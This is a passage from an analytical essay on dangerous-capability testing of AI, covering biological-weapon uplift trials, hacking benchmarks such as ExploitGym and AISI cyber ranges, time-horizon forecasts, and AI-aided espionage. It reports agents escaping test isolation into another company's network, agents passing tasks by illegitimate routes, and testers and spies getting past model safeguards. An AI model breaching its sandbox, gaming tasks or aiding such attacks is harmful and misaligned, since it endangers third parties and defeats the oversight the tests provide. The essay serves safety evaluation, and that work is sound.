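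The second is a question that asked every expert to pick, from all 24 areas, the three that worried them most. If they had picked at random, 12.5% would have chosen each area. The top choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8%, about twice that share, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, came 8th on this question but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale does not capture.

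Strictly speaking, the survey is not a horizon scan. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, argues that asking people about priority issues only catalogues ideas they already have. The MIT experts ranked a fixed list of 24 risks and could not add to it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) come closer to real scanning in the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, where they propose that developers screen each model quickly and broadly for unknown risks before releasing it.

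### Who the experts were, and how they influenced each other

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues. The MIT team invited 826 people through the channels it could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Only nine participants worked at leading AI companies, and 79% of those who gave a region lived in Europe or North America. Having people rate only their own speciality may raise the risk ratings further, since people often specialise in what they fear.

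Saeri and colleagues concede all of this, but reply that general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it does little to support the percentages. They add that their figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, which is not close enough for a decision about tests. In the worked example, a different project became the better choice when the chance of the harmful event fell below 6.6%, so a choice based on an estimate of 20% would be wrong if the true figure were 2%.

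Groupthink seems a smaller problem in a Delphi survey than it was for the British planners, because nobody has to contradict a superior in a meeting. Experts do see the majority view before they answer again, and the MIT survey filled in their earlier answers automatically, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. But after three rounds, the experts still differed sharply on the main question of how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

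### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

The strongest objection is that nobody had checked whether these experts forecast well. Their answers run to 2030, so nobody can check them yet, and some outcomes, such as a global loss of privacy, will be hard to judge even then.

Other forecasters have been checked, and they did poorly on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier contests, made forecasts about long-term dangers. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups expected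 much slower progress than occurred.

The institute found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so testers cannot simply adopt the most accurate forecasters' view of catastrophe. According to Saeri and colleagues, the tournament's estimates for AI catastrophes by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the MIT panel's. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as the deaths of about 800 million people, while the panel's threshold was one million, so the two sets of figures do not directly contradict each other.

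Wording alone can shift such estimates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2116. The forecast for tasks also moved by 13 years between surveys, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023.

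Experts have also overestimated AI, particularly how fast it would change working life. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2021.

For someone planning tests, errors about when an ability will arrive may matter more than errors about the chance of catastrophe, because they can leave too little time to prepare. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They expected the best model to score about 13% in June 2022 and to pass 50% only in 2025, but a model scored 50% in June 2022. A team that relied on the forecast and allowed nine months to build a safeguard for models at that level would have started about two years after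 a model reached it.

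## Tests for help with biological weapons, begun before any attack

AI has often improved faster than forecasters expected, which is a reason to build tests for the worst dangers early. Developers have done this most thoroughly for biological weapons. When they began in 2023, no known attack had involved a language model. A team that ranked failures by present harm would have worked on biased or false answers instead.

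The developers' threat model was that an AI system giving expert advice to anyone might remove an old obstacle to making biological weapons, which had always required training that few people have. The danger also met both conditions that favour early work. Safeguards take months to build, and the first attack could be a large one, perhaps with a contagious pathogen that nobody could recall once it was released.

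### From question sets to laboratory trials

The cheapest test is a set of questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. For each question, a model has to pick all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones. Specialists take the same test, so that testers can compare the model's score with theirs. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't answer questions about a technique probably can't teach it. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge. A would-be attacker must still ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work.

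Other written tests are closer to real use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and grades each protocol out of 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it also had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the grades were realistic.

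Unlike either of these kinds of test, an uplift trial involves the people who would use the model. A trial done on paper shows whether they can get good advice from the model, and one done in a laboratory shows whether they can also act on it.

Laboratory trials are slow. The largest so far took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run it. Four new leading models came out while the participants were working. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of question sets. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and another set, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million. A company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too little time for such a trial, but testers can rerun a question set on every new model.

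### Small effects in 2024, expert scores in 2025

The first uplift trials were small. In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which reported a trial with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Some used only the internet, and others also had a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards than the public one. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

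The same month, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Their participants wrote attack plans with or without a chatbot, and specialists graded the plans. Compared with plans written without a chatbot, the grades were slightly better with one chatbot and slightly worse with another, but again the differences were not significant. These participants used public chatbots, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial measured the models and their safeguards together.

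Both results were reassuring about the models of the time, but trials of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. The models then improved quickly. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, on questions in the virologists' own specialities. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52% and beat every expert who had taken the test. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, models overtook people with PhDs in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher.

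With these scores, companies lost the easiest way to show that a model was safe. As METR points out, they could use question sets to help rule out the risk as long as the models did worse than experts.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established that it could. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's own trials with novices contributed to the decision. Those trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon, though Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

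OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it expected its next generation of models to reach a similar level, according to *Bioweapons*, an unsigned online summary of research. In July it added safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Under this standard, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to release a model without safeguards. On the night before the Challenger launch, the burden was instead on the engineers to prove that the booster would fail.

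One drawback of the standard is that testers may be unable to rule out a danger either because the model is dangerous or because their test is too easy, and a developer who follows the standard responds the same way in both cases. How much this matters depends on how much the safeguards burden users. Anthropic and OpenAI still released their models. An important part of their protection was classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block the dangerous ones. Much of the burden falls on biologists whose legitimate questions are blocked by mistake. That is far less burdensome than withholding the model from everyone, so weaker evidence can justify these safeguards.

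Safeguards make it harder to get dangerous biological information from AI systems, but AISI's experts have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested. When they put dangerous biological questions to two leading systems released six months apart, they needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of the first and more than seven hours for the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

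METR's account also supports the argument from lead time. Classifiers of this kind probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that began only after a conclusive trial would have had to delay its release or go without them. METR adds that using classifiers early gives developers time to make them block fewer harmless questions.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest test of whether novices can use a model's knowledge to do laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers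 switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The researchers set goals and supplied a stocked laboratory but gave no instructions. They used a harmless stand-in virus that cannot multiply by itself. It is also simpler to make than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, so success would not have shown that a novice could make a dangerous virus.

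Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This surprised most of the 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The combined forecast was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would succeed.

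There were too few successes for the main comparison to be very informative. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Their data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

In growing cells, one of the easier tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis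 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they had planned.

The models of mid-2025 most likely gave novices a small advantage. A very large one is unlikely, which is useful to know because respondents surveyed by Parry and colleagues associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak.

### Whether hands-on skill is the obstacle

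Zhang and colleagues got a very different result on written and computer tasks with models of the same generation. Their novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone. Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The trial was smaller than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, while 47 others did longer computer tasks. But the effect is large, and AISI found a similar one. In its study, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a difficult virological procedure. If one in five would succeed without AI (an invented figure), slightly more than half would succeed with it, because the odds would rise from 1 to 4 to 4.7 to 4.

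This gap between written and laboratory results supports the most common criticism of written tests, which is that they overstate the danger because laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", the skill that people acquire only by practice. Participants' opinions in the laboratory trial also gave the criticism some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch someone else's hands. Over the weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models' usefulness, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

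Part of the gap has another explanation, however. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which a good model can do on paper. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) went on to finish. That figure overstated the lack of practical skill, because many of the 56 had also ordered wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished. The models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the most important mistakes.

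The 41% may overestimate what novices can do with good advice, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. SecureBio, whose staff did this analysis with RAND, also has a professional interest in written tests. Still, the part of the gap that came from bad advice will shrink as models improve, even if novices' manual skills do not.

The skill barrier may be lower than critics assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some evidence for this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did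 better. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the task where they looked for one. Keen participants may both use the model more and work harder, so AISI's finding is difficult to weigh until it publishes the details.

### What testers and developers found in 2026

Trials with novices cannot show how much AI helps people who already have the skill. Anthropic uses two thresholds, one for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports both uplift trials and probing of the model by experts. In trials with PhD-level biologists, those with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%, though even the best plan was not fully workable. These trials were also written exercises, and no comparable laboratory trial with experienced biologists seems to have been published.

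In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold, though still as a precaution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the model's release, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make weapons. The answer was no clearer than it had been at the first decision of this kind, more than a year earlier, even though models had improved. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced groups. Anthropic kept additional biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the general version of its September 2026 model.

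That month the company also published the first substantial evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of research with its models that could support the development of biological weapons. The researchers were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, and the company does not claim that they meant any harm. Most of their work could equally serve medicine. In one case, the classifiers limited a researcher to the company's weakest models, which helped mainly with clerical tasks. In two others, the work went ahead largely unhindered, because the classifiers are designed to keep novices away from known weapons and these scientists were studying new compounds.

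These cases partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the field knows little about how attackers use AI. They also expose a weakness in the original threat model, which led developers to concentrate on lone beginners. The worrying users Anthropic describes had training, institutional affiliations and, in some cases, access to laboratories, and they hid their identities or locations. Nobody could have learned this from question sets. Anthropic concludes that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose legitimacy it has checked.

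### Whether the tests were worth it without an attack

The critics' broader objection is that years of testing have gone into a risk that has not yet caused an incident, while known harms went untested. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made this argument carefully in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They found the existing studies immature and often speculative, and saw no sign that the models of the time posed an immediate risk. They were probably right about those models, and the laboratory trial a year later gave their conclusion further support.

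Defenders of the tests reply that this work had to come first. By the time a model could outscore virologists, developers had thresholds in place, and they soon added classifiers. Laws as well as company policies now address the risk. Anthropic concedes that its evaluations gave only ambiguous evidence of danger, but says it acted anyway, out of caution. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter issue on AI and biology, defends this decision, arguing that missing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm, so waiting for certainty is also risky.

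Missing a real danger would do far more harm than testing for one that never appears, because a contagious pathogen could kill people for years after its release. But this argument, like the calculation in favour of the Global Virome Project, sets no limit on how much to do. It is a strong reason to have some tests and a working safeguard, but a much weaker reason to add a tenth question set.

The lack of attacks does little to settle the dispute. Biological attacks were rare before language models existed, so both sides would expect a few quiet years. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI-aided attack at 5% a year and another at 0.1%. The probability of three years without an attack is 86% if the first is right and 99.7% if the second is. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely to be right should, after those three years, lower the first person's chance of being right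 from 50% to 46%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, three years without an attack don't even rule out a 60% annual chance of one at the 95% confidence level.

The relevant record is also shorter than three years, because models reached expert scores on the most practical questions only in 2025 and an attacker would need time to prepare. In the laboratory trial, about 19 out of 20 participants did not finish within eight weeks, even though they had a stocked laboratory and no need to hide.

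The absence of attacks doesn't show that developers' safeguards worked either, because there would also be none if nobody had tried. Freely downloadable models provide a partial check on whether safeguards explain the absence, because users can easily remove these models' safeguards. AISI cites estimates that these models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If so, anyone can now download a model about as capable as those that Anthropic and OpenAI protected in 2025, and the safeguards on those models only delayed access to that capability by months. If downloadable models circulate for many years and no attack follows, the sceptics will have a much stronger argument.

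### What would justify testing less

The best reason to test less would be a large laboratory trial that found no useful effect. Such a trial would need current models without safeguards and participants who had learned to use them well. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. A new trial should also include experienced biologists, who may need only a little help to become dangerous. Researchers would need more than 400 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce that number.

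If even the upper end of the plausible range were small, developers could relax some safeguards and wait for a clear improvement in the models before repeating the trial. They could not stop testing altogether, because a result for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next. METR proposes about two laboratory trials a year, with question sets used to test models released in between. It accepts the risk that a trial will reveal a danger after release, but only if the company can still tighten the model's safeguards, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

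Testers could also do less if something other than a lack of knowledge reliably stopped attackers. Screening DNA orders is a good candidate, but nearly every supplier would have to do it, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Investigators could check whether suppliers screen by placing test orders, and a long series of refusals would be better evidence of safety than another year without an attack.

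Some companies can already justify testing their best models less on easy biology questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks in biological question sets are no longer informative, while a group of harder ones still separates stronger models from weaker ones. A company that already treats its best models as able to help novices with known weapons will not change its safeguards because of one more high score on the easy questions. Its testers would do better to work on the hard tasks, on trials with skilled people and on attempts to get past the safeguards. The easy questions are still useful for small models and for models that a developer plans to make freely downloadable, because some of these may still score low enough to rule out serious help.

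## Tests of AI hacking ability, from early forecasts to real attacks

Forecasts about AI hacking, unlike those about biological weapons, can already be compared with real attacks. Testers started measuring hacking ability when AI systems had very little of it, and people have since used AI systems against real targets.

Shevlane and colleagues included hacking in their 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. Language models were then too weak to do much damage as hackers, so a team that ranked failures by present harm would have left hacking for later. The argument for testing early was that hacking is largely reading and writing code, which models were quickly getting better at. AISI, which has evaluated models since November 2023, made hacking one of its main subjects.

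### From apprentice tasks to expert tasks

AISI grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them, from apprentice (less than a year) to expert (more than ten years). In a typical task, the model gets access to a small, isolated system with a weakness in it and has to find a piece of text hidden behind that weakness. In late 2023, the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. By late 2025, they succeeded at about half, and that year AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert task.

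AI models still mostly failed at longer attacks. To test models on such attacks, AISI builds "cyber ranges", networks of computers that imitate a possible target. In 2025 it published results for the first three of nine stages in one range. Models increasingly completed the easiest stage but seldom the other two.

None of these scores was alarming by itself. They were useful mainly because testers could use the trend to estimate when models would become dangerous.

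### Turning test results into a forecast

A percentage score is hard to extrapolate because it can't rise above 100% and depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. METR therefore measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a task takes a human expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For each task it averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

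*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ),

where *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the model's "time horizon". When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is exactly one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and *k* is 1. It then has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 30 minutes and a 20% chance of completing one that takes eight hours. A horizon defined by 80% success is therefore much shorter than one defined by 50%, so readers have to check which one a tester uses.

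The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI system works on them, and agents usually finish much faster than people. A model also doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of completing each task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

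METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against the models' release dates. The horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR can describe the trend by its doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months.

### How far ability moves in nine months

The estimated doubling time has shortened. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated 196 days for models since 2019, but 89 days for models since 2024. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's figures in October 2026 implied 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

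Estimates for hacking alone are similar. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. Lyptus Research, working with ten security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

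In the worked example near the start, a safeguard took nine months to build. In that time, the horizon would grow as follows:

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Software, since 2019 | 196 days | 2.6 times |
| Software, since 2023 | 129 days | 4.4 times |
| Software, since 2024 | 89 days | 8.5 times |
| Hacking, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.2 times |
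| Hacking, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.8 times |

A team can use these figures to work out how early to start. Suppose the safeguard has to be ready by the time models can do hacking jobs that take an expert 40 hours (an invented threshold). The team should start when the horizon reaches about 18 hours if the doubling time is eight months, or about 11 hours if it is 4.7 months. If the team assumed eight months and the true figure was 4.7, it would start with just over five months left and finish nearly four months late.

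The measurements are weakest for the long tasks that matter most. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. AISI had only six tasks of that length. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much computation a model may use so that it can compare models over time. Without that limit, the best models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon for them. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

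Some of these errors matter less than they seem to. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). At a doubling time of 129 days, horizons grow enough to offset a 20% reduction in about six weeks. An error in the doubling time is more serious because its effect grows with the length of the forecast.

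People who know the trend well can still forecast too little progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks at the end of 2026, with only a one in five chance that it would be above roughly 40 hours. But Metavert reports that, by METR's corrected estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours when it was released in February. If the horizon doubled every 129 days, it would reach about 60 hours by December. METR's tasks are too short to show whether it did.

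### Real attacks began before models could work alone

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made the main decisions. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes this as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI.

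AISI's tests had shown that models were improving quickly, but not that they could carry out an attack like the one Anthropic disclosed. In its 2025 results, models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. In April 2026, five months after Anthropic's disclosure, AISI first reported that a model had completed one of its ranges.

The most likely reason is that AISI was testing models that worked alone, while the spies chose the targets and stepped in at important moments. A model that gets stuck halfway through a cyber range fails the test, but a skilled person can help it past the obstacle. Some of the biological trials measured what people could do with a model's help, and a similar trial with experienced hackers might have given an earlier warning.

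Reports of attacks became more frequent in 2026. Booz Allen mentions that suspected Chinese hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. On 25 November Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of the system it uses to issue export permits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Canada Detects AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks had also recently targeted the European Commission and a British government department.

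It is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to an attack. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) reported that the government said only that the intruders had apparently used AI tools. Booz Allen also advises the United States to invest more in AI for both attack and defence, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as large. But the danger is no longer hypothetical, so even a team that followed the prevalence rule would now test for it.

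### ExploitGym: turning known flaws into attacks

After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker still has to turn it into a working attack, which is often much harder. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on this skill using 898 real flaws from widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system and the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

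An AI agent receives a program, a description of a flaw in it and an input that triggers the flaw. It then has two hours to gain control that an outsider should not have. To prove it has succeeded, it must retrieve a secret value from the target. Another AI agent checks the record to confirm that the first one used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues judged 58 attempts themselves and compared their verdicts with those of two AI judges. One agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

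Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, or 13%. GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and none of the other four models exploited more than 15. The researchers had switched off some of the standard defences for such software. When they repeated the successful attacks with the defences on, 45 of Claude Mythos Preview's and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked.

Even without defences, the scores probably understate what the models can do. Each model had only one attempt at each flaw and no specialised tools. When the researchers extended the time limit to six hours, Claude Mythos Preview kept finding new attacks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Wang and colleagues also exclude cases where a model reached the secret value by a route other than the intended flaw, though a real attacker would count these as successes. Claude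 Mythos Preview did this in 69 cases and GPT-5.5 in 90.

The results also show how a test can confuse capability with propensity. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only 7 flaws, fewer than half as many as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. It often concluded early that an attack was impossible and stopped. Its lower score may reflect stopping sooner, so the score alone doesn't show that the newer model is less dangerous.

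Tests like this are cheaper and more realistic than biological ones. Running GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per flaw, or roughly $31,000 for a complete run, compared with $1.9 million for the laboratory trial with novices. That trial had to substitute a harmless virus, whereas the hacking agents attack the same software that real attackers do, although in isolation. The isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's network during an ExploitGym run.

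### From one flaw to a whole network

AISI's ranges test whether a model can carry out a complete attack on a network. The first range a model completed was The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

By then, AISI had begun building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took it five months to design, build and secure. This range has better security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack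 a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Thesis9 also lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Nobody was defending the network, and a real security team might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. AISI still considers the result a conservative estimate, partly because the models did original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before.

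The speed with which models solved Zero Energy is harder to dismiss. AISI had spent five months on the test, which was meant to remain difficult for some time, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027, Geo News reported.

### Who acted on the warning

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by restricting what their models will do in hacking tasks and giving approved security researchers fuller access. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards a working attack on any of the flaws. This is good evidence that the filters stop direct requests, but weaker evidence that they stop attackers who disguise what they want. The spies Anthropic caught in 2025 had managed to use a public model.

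The British government also used the results. AISI shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses. By May 2026, NCSC had published guidance on using AI to find flaws. In December it followed the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

According to AISI, people who defend computer systems have also reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws. Reporting a flaw often helps because the software's makers can then fix it.

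When people find more software flaws, attacks can increase even if attackers exploit the same share of them. In a hypothetical case where people report 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% each year, the number of exploited flaws would double from 500 to 1,000. The steady share would suggest that AI had not made attackers much better at exploiting the average flaw. Neither figure would measure the damage, since one flaw in a popular program can harm more people than a thousand in obscure ones.

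Defenders don't have long to respond. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that did best in its hacking tests, was four months behind the leading closed models on short tasks and seven months behind on ranges. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months. With a lag of four to seven months, an organisation that waits for an alarming test of a closed model and then takes nine months to improve its defences would finish two to five months after attackers could download a similarly capable model.

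### The objection that warnings can come too late

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had predicted some of these problems in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a test can establish only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task might still succeed with better tools, more training or different instructions.

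On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team gave the same model better tools and a different way of working, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that testers can rely on precursors. Many safety frameworks assume a "safety buffer", a gap between a precursor ability that serves as a warning and the dangerous ability. If the gap is smaller than expected, a model may cross it between two tests. There may also be no gap, because a single improvement can produce both abilities at once. They conclude that developers should not make evaluations their main way of keeping AI systems safe.

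The record since 2023 supports the first argument. AISI raised a leading model's score by nearly ten percentage points in two weeks by improving the model's tools and instructions. But tests can also overstate ability. Metavert reports that, on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, meaning that the agent had found a way around the task. Successes with the defences off or with a head start are also weaker evidence than they seem. Testers need to examine successes as well as failures before treating a score as a lower bound on ability.

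The evidence on precursors is mixed. Models did learn easier things first, completing apprentice tasks before expert ones and attacks on a weakly defended network before attacks on a stronger one. About two years passed between AISI's first tests and the espionage campaign, long enough to build several safeguards. Anyone who followed the results could have expected models to become useful to hackers.

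The last steps came with much less warning. The campaign began before any model had completed one of AISI's ranges, so anyone waiting for that signal would have acted too late. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models then went from failing every attempt to succeeding in every completed run, with no partial success in between. This is close to Barnett and Thiergart's case of a smaller gap than expected. Their more worrying case, in which no precursor appears, has not happened with hacking.

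Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests work better for misuse than for AI systems acting on their own. To assess misuse, testers only need to draw out more of a model's ability than attackers can, and developers can help by giving them versions without safeguards. Testers lose this advantage with downloadable models, and a government's hackers may have more time and skill than they have.

Their objection is therefore a good reason to act on weaker signals, but not to test less. In the earlier example, the team had to start at a horizon of 11 hours to be ready for a danger at 40 hours. If its tests find only half of the model's real ability, it should start when the measured horizon is between five and six hours. The drawback of such a margin is that the team will sometimes build a safeguard long before anyone needs it. The team can choose the margin's size only if it has measured ability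 for long enough to see a trend, and testers can't always fill in missing measurements later. When METR revised its tasks in 2026, it could not retest some older models because their developers had withdrawn them.

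## Flattery and emotional dependence in chatbots, common failures tested late

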